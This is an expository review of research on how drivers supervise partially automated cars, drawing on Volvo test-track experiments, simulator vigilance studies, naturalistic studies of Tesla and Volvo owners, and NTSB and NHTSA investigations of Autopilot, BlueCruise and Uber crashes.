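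The 28% gives some idea of how reliable a car must be to match a human driver. Victor and colleagues cite Swedish data showing one crash with severe or fatal injuries for every 126 million km that passenger cars travel on motorways. If drivers miss 28% of the failures that could cause such a crash, the car can have no more than one of these failures about every 35 million km to match that record. This estimate is rough because the 28% comes from a single staged event that gave drivers about three seconds to act.

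### The same event after a takeover request

In the Volvo experiments, drivers had to work out for themselves that they needed to intervene. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, staged the same event on a test track with an inflatable car, but drivers received a request to take over. Thirty-three Volvo employees rode for half an hour in a car that appeared to have conditional automation (Level 3) but was controlled by a driver hidden in the back seat. They could read, use their phones or play with a tablet. Another 15 participants drove with adaptive cruise control and steered for themselves.

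The car issued its takeover request 9 seconds before it would have reached the object for 17 of the drivers and 18 seconds before for the other 16. They had to press two buttons on the steering wheel to switch the automation off. All 33 avoided the object, as did the 15 with adaptive cruise control.

In the third Volvo experiment, 8 of the 30 drivers who met an inflatable car hit it. In the later experiment, in which drivers received a request to take over, none of the 33 crashed. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the request had no effect. With only 33 drivers, though, the true crash rate with a request could still be as high as about 11%. The instructions also differed between the experiments, and the drivers in the later one had practised taking over several times.

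Drivers who had been free to look away for half an hour did better than drivers in the earlier experiments, who were supposed to supervise the car for that long. Pipkorn and colleagues explain this by who was in charge when the object appeared. Their drivers had already switched the automation off, so they knew that nobody else would steer, and they had had time to put down their phones and take hold of the wheel. In the earlier experiments, some drivers were still waiting for the car to act when they hit the object.

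In Pipkorn and colleagues' experiment, the car issued a takeover request before the lead car swerved. A real car could do this if it were approaching the end of a mapped road or had received a report of an obstacle. The experiment shows how well drivers respond when the car issues a request, but it does not show how they would respond if a car that normally issued one failed to do so.

None of the 15 drivers using adaptive cruise control crashed, compared with 8 of the 30 supervising drivers who met an inflatable car in the third Volvo experiment. Both groups had followed the same kind of lead car for half an hour, but the adaptive cruise control users kept their hands on the wheel and steered themselves. If the two groups were equally likely to crash, all eight crashes would fall among the supervising drivers only about 3% of the time. This suggests that automated steering added to the risk.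 However, the comparison is between two experiments with different instructions, and it concerns the degree of automation rather than its reliability.

### First reaction and regained control

Takeover time usually means the time a driver takes to switch the automation off, whether by braking, steering or pressing a button. Pipkorn and colleagues also timed the steps before and after this. The averages were as follows:

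| Time after the takeover request | Request 9 seconds ahead | Request 18 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the instrument display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes stay on the road until the object | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

Drivers reacted in under a second, but took about six times as long to regain control, and longer still to settle their eyes on the road. Most looked at the display first because the message appeared there. With 9 seconds' warning, the average driver's eyes settled on the road 3.3 seconds before the object, just before the lead car swerved. Drivers given 18 seconds used some of the extra time to look elsewhere.

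Averages also hide the slowest drivers. Two drivers pressed the buttons too briefly or missed them, and had to try again. A third was using a phone and a notebook and had both feet up on the seat when the request came, so she needed time to put things down and change position. All three happened to have 18 seconds. With 9 seconds, each would have had much less time left to look at the road.

The extra warning made the manoeuvre gentler. Drivers who had 18 seconds of warning slowed down a little and swerved less sharply than those using adaptive cruise control, while drivers who had 9 seconds swerved about 1.2 times as hard as the cruise-control users. Everyone got past the object, so counting crashes alone would not have revealed this difference.

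Earlier simulator experiments had more worrying results. In one by Gold and colleagues, described by Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers taking over from automation had 5 or 7 seconds to avoid a hazard. Compared with people driving by hand, they steered late, strayed out of their lane, or braked and swerved so hard that accelerations were two to three times as high. In most such experiments, the request to take over came as the hazard appeared, about 7 seconds before the potential collision. Drivers who had been reading had to find the wheel and avoid the hazard in those few seconds, while those driving by hand could start avoiding it at once.

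In a 2019 review that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, McDonald and colleagues estimated that each extra second of time budget adds about 0.27 seconds to takeover time. Drivers seem to use only some of the additional time. On this estimate, an increase from 9 to 18 seconds should have slowed takeovers by about 2.4 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues found a difference of only 0.6 seconds, and their data make a difference above about 1.8 seconds unlikely.

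The design of the request may explain this. Both groups saw the same red bar shrink over the six seconds they had to switch the automation off, and nobody told them how far away the object was. Drivers may have responded to the countdown rather than to the time left before they reached the object. If so, a car could ask earlier without making drivers respond more slowly.

Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), reports that drivers looked at the road ahead less than people driving by hand for up to 15 seconds after a request to take over. This is close to the 15 to 25 seconds that Schwarz and colleagues estimated from their simulator. But drivers who took over coped with the hazards that followed, and Pipkorn argues that simulator studies have exaggerated the effects of automated driving. People may take more risks in a simulator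 because they know they can't get hurt, and experimenters tend to stage more critical situations there.

### Hazard detection over a longer drive

A driver who has supervised a car for half an hour may respond badly because the car has been reliable, or because watching for that long has dulled the driver's attention. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews research on the vigilance decrement in cars where the driver serves as the backup. It reports that in classic monitoring tasks, most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. If driving follows the same pattern, most of the decline in the Volvo drivers' attention had happened well before the object appeared.

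McWilliams and Ward also cite an analysis of one advanced system on public roads whose drivers had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. At motorway speeds, a driver could easily go two hours without having to intervene.

The review covers only studies in which drivers had no second task, so phones and films cannot explain the results. Drivers commonly responded more slowly to critical events the longer they had driven, and more slowly than people driving by hand. They also reported feeling less engaged after supervising a car. However, only two of the 20 papers in the review's main table involved driving on real roads.

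To trace a decline over time, researchers need to test each driver repeatedly, which makes the drive less like one with a near-faultless car. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-minute simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues that took this approach. Drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel when they spotted a hazard, some while driving manually and others while supervising partial automation (Level 2). The two groups did not differ significantly overall. But as the drive went on, the supervising drivers' ability to tell hazards from harmless events declined faster than the manual drivers' did, and they reported more hazards that weren't there.

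This is evidence that drivers' attention declines faster when they supervise a car than when they drive it. It also shows how a short experiment could miss the problem, because the average over the whole drive was much the same in both cases. But Greenlee and colleagues compared automation with manual driving, so their result doesn't show whether attention would decline even faster in a more reliable car. Pressing a button also requires much less of a driver than deciding to brake, as Lee and colleagues point out.

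### Hands-off driving by day and after dark

Lee and colleagues' experiment measured how drivers used the steering wheel and pedals. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town at 30 mph, by hand and with hands-off partial automation, in daylight and after dark. Each of the four drives lasted about nine minutes and contained six events. In three of them, a pedestrian stepped into the road or an oncoming car turned across the driver's path, and the driver had to act to avoid a crash. In the other three, the pedestrian stopped at the kerb or the oncoming car waited.

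The automation could not detect or respond to any hazard, and the researchers told the drivers so. The drivers therefore had no reason to wait for the car to brake.

Drivers noticed the hazards about as early with automation as without it. Eye-tracking showed a significant difference in only one of the six events, in which a pedestrian stopped at the left-hand kerb. Drivers looked at that pedestrian about half a second sooner when the car was steering. But they responded later with automation in all three events that required them to act. The delay was about 0.6 seconds for a pedestrian from the right. It was about a second for a pedestrian from the left and for the oncoming car, long enough for a car to travel 13 metres at 30 mph.

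People driving by hand often slowed or steered before the hazard had fully developed. For example, they typically responded about half a second before the pedestrian from the left became a danger, while supervising drivers responded about 0.4 seconds after. Supervising drivers were also less likely to react to pedestrians who turned out to be harmless.

Darkness mostly affected when drivers looked at pedestrians on the left, which was about half a second later than in daylight. For the pedestrian who stepped out, this difference narrowly missed the researchers' stricter threshold for significance. Lighting did not significantly change how soon drivers acted when they had to, and darkness did not lengthen the delay from automation.

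The delay looks much like the one in the Volvo experiments, where people also saw the hazard but acted late. Yet it cannot have come from trust that a reliable car would cope. Part of the delay may be the time drivers needed to reach for the wheel. Lee and colleagues cite a recent study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers with their hands on the wheel responded faster to silent failures than drivers with their hands off. The instructions probably contributed too. Drivers had to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking early for a pedestrian who then stopped would have switched it off unnecessarily.

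If automation can delay drivers by up to a second when they know the car will not help, some of the Volvo drivers might have been late even in a car they had seen fail many times. An experimenter would have to subtract this delay to isolate the effect of reliability. Lee and colleagues measured the delay in nine-minute drives with a hazard nearly every minute, but nobody has measured it in drivers who know the car will not brake and have gone half an hour without a hazard.

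## Observation of drivers using partial automation on public roads

People in a simulator or on a test track know that the drive will soon end and that the researchers have probably planned something. Owners of cars with partial automation (Level 2) use it for months on familiar roads, in real traffic, with a phone within reach. Researchers can film these drivers to see where they look and what they do with their hands. Finding out whether the car's reliability caused that behaviour is much harder, because researchers have almost no control over how often a production car fails.

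### The combined results of 41 studies

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared partial automation with manual driving. Nineteen took place on roads and 22 in simulators. To average results from different measures, the paper expressed each difference in standard deviations. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

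| Outcome | Samples | Average difference with partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from the road and traffic | 17 | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Other tasks, such as using a phone | 10 | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |
| Other tasks, simulators only | 3 | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |
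| Other tasks, roads only | 7 | 0.11 more | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |

The gaze result is the most solid. It did not differ significantly between roads and simulators, and there was no sign that researchers had failed to publish studies that found no effect. There were signs of this for workload and other tasks.

On real roads, the increase in tasks other than driving was small and could be due to chance. Drivers may take more care when they could get hurt, but Vasta and Biondi note that researchers monitored the drivers or restricted their phone use in many of these studies, which would hide an increase.

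The workload result is harder to interpret because it fits more than one explanation. Vasta and Biondi suggest, much as underload theory does, that bored drivers find other things to do, which brings their workload back up to a comfortable level. But workload would also be equal if supervising a car were as demanding as driving it.

### Why single studies disagree

Some studies disagree because they measure different things. Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week and used Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. According to Vasta and Biondi's summary, the average total time drivers spent looking away from the road was no different with Autopilot on, but the longest spells became longer. The longest spells may matter more for safety, because a driver who looks away once for ten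 seconds could miss an entire three-second time budget, while one who looks away ten times for one second each could not.

In a study by Noble and colleagues, also included in the meta-analysis, 19 drivers looked away from the road more often and for more total time with the system on, but their average glance away was not longer. They did not do more secondary tasks overall, but they were more likely to browse on a phone. Counting all secondary tasks equally could therefore hide an increase in phone browsing, which is one of the most dangerous.

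Experience also seems to matter. In two of the road studies, by Naujoks and colleagues and by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, the drivers who did more things besides driving when partial automation was on were those who already had experience with it. We would expect this if people relax after many uneventful drives. However, people who choose to buy and use these systems may have been more willing to look away from the start.

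Researchers' instructions can also affect how distracted drivers are. Cooper and colleagues had 30 people drive for six to eight weeks, sometimes telling them which mode to use and sometimes letting them choose. Drivers did fewer things besides driving when they could choose than when they were told to drive by hand or with automation. Studies that tell people to keep the system on may therefore overstate how distracted drivers are in daily life.

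### Glances with Tesla's Autopilot

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando and colleagues (2021) studied 290 non-emergency occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off on a motorway. The recordings came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that followed owners of the Model S and Model X, according to Electrek. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on, and fewer of them were related to driving. Fleet Management Weekly's *Tesla drivers using Autopilot watch the road less MIT study shows* reports that drivers did not compensate with longer looks at the road ahead.

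Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) report in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* that Morando and colleagues found drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving by hand and 64% with partial automation on. The share of time spent looking elsewhere thus rose by half, from 24% to 36%.

Part of that gap may come from the choice of comparison. The model used manual driving from just after drivers had switched Autopilot off, perhaps often because they were about to change lanes or leave the motorway. They had good reason to watch the road closely then, and might have looked away more during ordinary manual driving.

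*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a related study of 16 Tesla owners, tested whether drivers' attention falls because of prolonged automated driving. Glances down and towards the centre screen increased immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. A vigilance decrement, which develops over time, cannot explain an immediate change. These owners seem to have started each stretch of automated driving already expecting to need less attention, or in the habit of giving less.

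### Four weeks with a 2017 Volvo

To see how such expectations or habits form, researchers need to start with drivers who are new to the system. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 commuters around Boston for four weeks each. MIT ran the study jointly with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers. The cars had Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with steering and is meant to be used with hands on the wheel. Most participants had never driven with adaptive cruise control.

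The dealer updated the cars' software twice during the project, in June 2017 and July 2018, though the researchers had not asked for this. The researchers therefore split the drivers into three groups: those who drove before the first update (A), between the two (B) and after the second (C). They used video of motorway driving to measure how often drivers did something that occupied their eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming.

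| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist analysed, first and second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

The results for groups A and B look like a clear example of growing complacency. At first, drivers did this less with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, perhaps because they were monitoring an unfamiliar system. The share of time they spent doing it more than tripled in the second half.

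The last column is a reason for caution, because group B's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of video from ten people, nearly all of it eating, drinking, grooming or handling objects. Nobody in that group manipulated a phone while Pilot Assist was on in the second half. One or two long meals could account for much of the increase. The increase in group A was not statistically significant. Drivers in that group also did more of these things when driving by hand, so they may partly have been getting used to the car or the cameras.

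Group C was distracted for about a third of the time from the start. This does not rule out gradual learning, because group C's drivers used Pilot Assist for about two hours each in the first half, compared with about ten minutes in group A. If people learn from hours of use rather than weeks of ownership, group C could have relaxed within the first few days.

The first update was similar to a change in reliability. A researcher who drove the cars before and after it noticed that the steering now stayed on in places where it used to cut out, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines. Group B's car therefore reached its limits less often than group A's, but was otherwise much the same. The two groups behaved similarly with Pilot Assist in the first half, and group B was somewhat more distracted in the second. But with so few drivers and so little video, the study could have missed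 even a large effect of reliability.

Comparing group C with the others is even less useful. The second update made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent, which should if anything have reduced distraction. But group C's training emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limitations, and the researchers used a different measure of commuting to recruit group C. Either difference could have made group C's drivers more relaxed.

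### Learning when the reminder will come

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. The cars ran various 2021 and 2022 versions of Tesla's software. Autopilot monitored drivers' attention through the force they applied to the steering wheel, not through the cabin camera.

If Autopilot detected no force, it showed a silent message and a flashing blue light. A driver who didn't respond, usually within about 15 seconds, got a beep and then more beeps. Finally, the car slowed down and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout.

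Over a month, the drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. They stopped 98% of the reminders at the silent stage.

| Week | Silent-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Over the weeks, drivers triggered more reminders but let fewer of them escalate. They also looked away more and spent more time on activities unrelated to driving. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before they had to respond. The fall in lockouts is weaker evidence about drivers in general, because one person had 12 of the 16.

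Drivers also became less likely to have a hand on the wheel when a reminder began, from 80% of reminders in the first week to 43% in the fourth. Most early reminders therefore went to drivers who were already touching the wheel but not turning it. Those drivers may have learned that holding the wheel did not prevent a reminder, while a quick nudge always ended one. Some nudged the wheel with a knee, and others turned a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which Autopilot also accepted.

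In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the institute's president, David Harkey, describes this as ordinary learning, in which people who find that nudging the steering wheel counts as paying attention will nudge it. Drivers adapted to the timing of the reminders, which was quite regular. They could learn that timing without learning anything about how well the car steers.

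The results therefore don't show that Autopilot's reliability made people less attentive, although drivers would presumably have kept their hands on the wheel if the car had swerved every few miles. The researchers also analysed behaviour only in the seconds around each reminder, so a driver who nudged the wheel often enough to avoid reminders could have spent the rest of the time looking at a phone without appearing in the data.

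### Owners who stop using the system

Cameras record what drivers do, but not why they switch a system off. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. FSD Beta, first released in October 2020, also drove on city streets. Nordhoff found the participants, 91% of whom were men, through online forums, so they were probably more enthusiastic and better informed than most owners.

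One Tesla owner was on an interstate in perfect weather when his car braked from 80 mph to about 40 mph for no apparent reason. He didn't use the system for about a month afterward. Owners call this phantom braking, and some blamed it on Tesla's decision to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. A program that searched the interviews for related words near each other found 25 mentions of sudden braking, but this count doesn't show how many people experienced it.

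Giving up a system after one fright can be undertrust. If the car seldom brakes without cause and otherwise drives well, the owner loses its benefits for a month because of a single vivid event. But he may have been right to stop using it, since braking that hard on a fast road risks a rear-end crash and he could not know how soon it would happen again. Another owner, whose car had repeatedly braked hard on an empty desert road, responded to the same kind of automation surprise by supervising the system more closely. He kept using it and said that he had to be ready at any time.

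Owners also described intervening before they knew whether the car would make a mistake. One took over because he feared a head-on collision, though he thought the car would probably have corrected itself. Such caution is sensible, but drivers who take over early don't find out how reliably the car would have recovered, so they could stay too distrustful of it. The gauge experiments carried the opposite risk, because people who never learned of the failures they missed could stay too trusting.

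Several owners adjusted their trust in the car to the situation, as calibration requires. One kept FSD Beta "on a very short leash" on roads where he had not tested it. Another would not use it when tired, because it needed close supervision.

A third driver used Autopilot on motorways when he did not want to worry about driving, but avoided FSD Beta because he did not want to "babysit the car". The more troublesome system did not lead him to supervise more carefully, because he drove himself instead. This matters for the idea that a less reliable car keeps its driver alert, because outside an experiment drivers can respond to unreliability by switching the system off. The people who still have it on may therefore be those who trust it most or mind supervising least.

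### Habit or experience of reliability

Drivers could grow less attentive over time because they have seen the car drive well, or because looking away has become a habit that no longer depends on how well it drives. If habit is the main cause, drivers should keep looking away even after the car starts driving worse, whereas drivers responding to experience should become more attentive after a failure and relax again as they travel farther without another.

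The interviews support the view that drivers' experience with the system affects whether they use it. One owner tried each new version of FSD Beta on the same stretches of road, stopped using it if it did something very bad a few times, and tried again after the next update. Others also stopped using it after a bad release. People acting purely from habit would not do this. Experience may not affect attention in the same way, because drivers choose deliberately whether to turn the system on but may glance at a phone automatically. No one measured where these owners looked before and after a bad release.

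In the second half of the Volvo study, people were slightly less likely to use adaptive cruise control or Pilot Assist, yet groups A and B became more distracted with Pilot Assist on. Their growing distraction therefore did not come from a stronger habit of using automation, but it could have come from a habit of eating or grooming whenever the car was steering. The immediate change when Tesla owners switched on Autopilot could reflect either expectations or habits, because an owner with months of practice would have firmly established both.

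Researchers could separate the two by recording every failure, every time the driver had to step in, and where the driver was looking. They could then check whether drivers looked away less after a failure and how many uneventful kilometres it took for their old behaviour to return. They would also need to compare drivers who had used the system for the same number of hours but experienced different numbers of failures. None of the studies described here did this.

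### Selection, missing failures and older software

Drivers decide when to switch the system on, which complicates even a careful comparison between automated and manual driving. They probably prefer easy roads and light traffic, where people look away more even when driving manually. *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Morando of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, found that glances depended closely on the light and on whether the driver was following another car, as well as on automation. Comparing all automated driving with all manual driving could therefore exaggerate the effect of the system.

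These studies also contain hardly any dangerous failures. Reagan and colleagues analysed about 8,600 miles and Mueller and colleagues about 12,200, far too little to estimate how often an inattentive driver fails to prevent a crash. Longer glances away should make drivers more likely to miss silent failures, but drivers may save those glances for moments when little is likely to go wrong. NHTSA's guidelines count a task as distracting if it takes single glances longer than two seconds, or more than 12 seconds of looking away in total. Vasta and Biondi point out that the agency developed these limits for manual driving and that the limits may not suit a car that steers itself.

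The cars have also changed. The Volvos were 2017 models, and the newest software in the Model 3s dated from 2022. Both monitored attention through the steering wheel. Nudging the wheel would not pass the attention check in a newer hands-free car that uses a camera to track where the driver is looking, so its drivers may learn different tricks, or fewer. Drivers have more to supervise in a car that also handles city junctions, but the evidence here on such cars comes from interviews, which cannot show how long drivers looked away.

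Researchers cannot randomly assign owners more or less reliable cars, but a manufacturer could approximate this by sending improved software to a random half of its cars a month before the rest. Any difference in drivers' gaze between the two halves during that month would be due to the update. The update would have to leave the reminders and the display unchanged. Otherwise, as with group C's Volvos, researchers could not tell whether drivers were responding to better driving or to different warnings.

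## Crash investigations and accident statistics

The studies of owners on public roads recorded hardly any dangerous failures, whereas crash investigators see only the failures that nobody caught. Investigators can often work out how long a hazard was in view, what the car did and where the driver was looking. They learn much less about drives on which someone noticed the problem in time to avoid a crash.

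### A stopped car in San Antonio

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one of the best-documented crashes with partial automation (Level 2) in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, with Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system on. A Honda had stopped in the same lane, for reasons investigators could not establish. The Ford hit it without braking or swerving and killed the Honda's driver.

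The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), which the Ford covered in about 12 seconds. At that speed a car needs about 70 metres to stop under hard braking, so a driver could have stopped by braking two and a half seconds before reaching the Honda, which left more than nine seconds to notice it. The driver would have needed some of that time to realise that the Honda was stationary, because the image of a distant car grows slowly. It only doubled in size over the first six seconds. Still, another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda shortly before.

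Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at those speeds the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and cause needless sudden braking. The automatic emergency braking had no such limit, but it needed high certainty before it acted, and Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the system to react in conditions like these.

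The cruise control would therefore not have responded to any stopped car at this speed. The Ford had covered 11,970 miles, but stopped cars in fast traffic are so rare that a driver could go thousands of miles without finding this out. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limitation.

The car's camera system alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time because he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds he looked back and forth between the road and the centre screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. The NTSB puts his total time looking ahead during those five seconds at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. His last look at the road lasted 0.2 seconds, long enough to reset the system's five-second timer, so the system classed him as attentive and gave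 no further alert.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation, as the probable cause, and the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. The evidence of distraction is strong, but the overreliance is an inference, since people who drive by hand also look at maps. However, the driver whose data Kujala and colleagues reanalysed would go only about 0.9 seconds without seeing the road at this speed. Someone steering by hand could hardly have looked away for five seconds at a time without leaving the lane, so the automation at least made such long glances possible.

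Even an attentive driver might not have expected a stopped car on a quiet motorway. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which people briefly viewed footage of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, people missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. The experiment concerned rare hazards, not rare failures by a car to handle them.

Eight days later, another Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed two men. NTSB again cited overreliance on the automation, but its role is much harder to isolate in this crash because the driver might well have crashed without the automation. Her estimated blood alcohol level was about twice the legal limit, she was probably using her phone, and she was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Because of a bend in the road, she could see the stopped cars for at most about five seconds before reaching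 them, compared with nearly eight seconds at the speed limit.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed the woman at the wheel to watch for the car's mistakes. She had been operating it for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

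The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. METRO Magazine reports that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB found that she looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

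*Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to see and avoid the pedestrian. At 39 mph, a car travels about 35 metres in two seconds and needs about 19 metres to stop. An operator with two seconds would therefore have had to brake within about 0.9 seconds to stop in time, though braking later would still have softened the impact. With four seconds, the operator would have had nearly three to react.

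The safety driver in the Herzberg crash had looked away for 34% of the trip. Morando and colleagues found a similar figure, 36%, among ordinary owners using Autopilot, so her total was not unusual. Her inattention mattered because one of her glances away fell in the few seconds when Herzberg was in view.

NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the immediate cause. Roads & Bridges' *NTSB determines probable cause of Uber automated test vehicle crash in Arizona* lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes. The crash is weak evidence that high reliability makes people stop watching, because the system was still in development, the operator was a paid monitor, and her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. If she was already looking at her phone when she began monitoring, the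 length of the watch cannot explain her inattention.

### Failures of steering

In the crashes in San Antonio, Philadelphia and Tempe, the car failed to respond to something ahead. An automated system can also steer a car into danger, as Tesla's Autopilot did in Mountain View, California, in 2018. The car entered the area between a motorway and an exit and hit a barrier, killing the driver. Autopilot had sped up before the impact because the car had not detected the barrier, according to Computing's *Tesla in fatal 2018 crash didn't even brake, finds official report*. The NTSB blamed the system's limitations, the driver's overreliance on it and his distraction, probably by a game on his phone.

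Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, describe a crash in October 2022 in which a car with partial automation left a motorway by a curved ramp without slowing. The system then switched off without warning, and the driver did not swerve until just before hitting the guardrail. They attribute the crash partly to over-reliance but do not report where the driver was looking. A driver who had been watching closely might also have waited for the car to slow, as many of the Volvo test-track drivers did.

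### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after a Tesla hit a lorry crossing its path in May 2016, and closed that inquiry without identifying a defect trend. It opened a second inquiry in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had run into emergency vehicles at the roadside, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA22002) in June 2022.

By the time it finished, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows:

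| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated to the crash | 81 | 7 |
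| Other | 37 | 0 |

The first three rows cover the 467 crashes in which NHTSA saw a pattern. The frontal crashes bear most directly on drivers' attention. For 109 of them, the agency could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was at least ten seconds. It was less than two seconds in only eight.

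In 82% of the 135 incidents where the agency could also establish how drivers responded, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In almost as many, the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. Drivers on the Volvo test track had only about three seconds to respond after the lead car revealed the object. Many of the Tesla drivers had more time than that but did not brake or steer.

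These drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that the checks were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving, and that this mismatch opened a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which amounts to overtrust.

NHTSA attributed drivers' overtrust in Autopilot to how easy the system was to switch on and how firmly it controlled the steering. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also thought that the name "Autopilot" invited too much trust. These factors have little to do with how often Autopilot failed, and could make drivers less watchful even in a car that failed often.

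In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 American cars with Autopilot. A software update made the visual alerts more prominent and allowed the car to suspend automated steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, according to Digital Trends (2026). NHTSA closed investigation EA22002 in April 2024 and on the same day opened a new query into whether the recall had worked, because some updated cars had already crashed.

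### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars with the system and is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but NHTSA can also close one without finding a defect.

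NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the system failed to warn drivers in time. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, the car also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related, and it believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have hidden others.

Inattention is only part of the explanation here. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. A driver who looks up and sees some haze cannot tell whether it is impairing the cameras, and so cannot adjust their trust to the situation.

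Regulators have been less concerned about unneeded braking. NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into Teslas that slowed suddenly for no visible reason, saying the demonstrated hazard was low, though it did not rule out a defect. Drivers file many complaints about such braking even when it causes few crashes, whereas a failure to brake may go unreported until there is a collision.

### First accounts of a crash

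Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was on, and that the main evidence was the driver's statement. If his account is correct, the car failed to handle the closure, and it either failed to detect with its camera that he was asleep or detected this and did too little.

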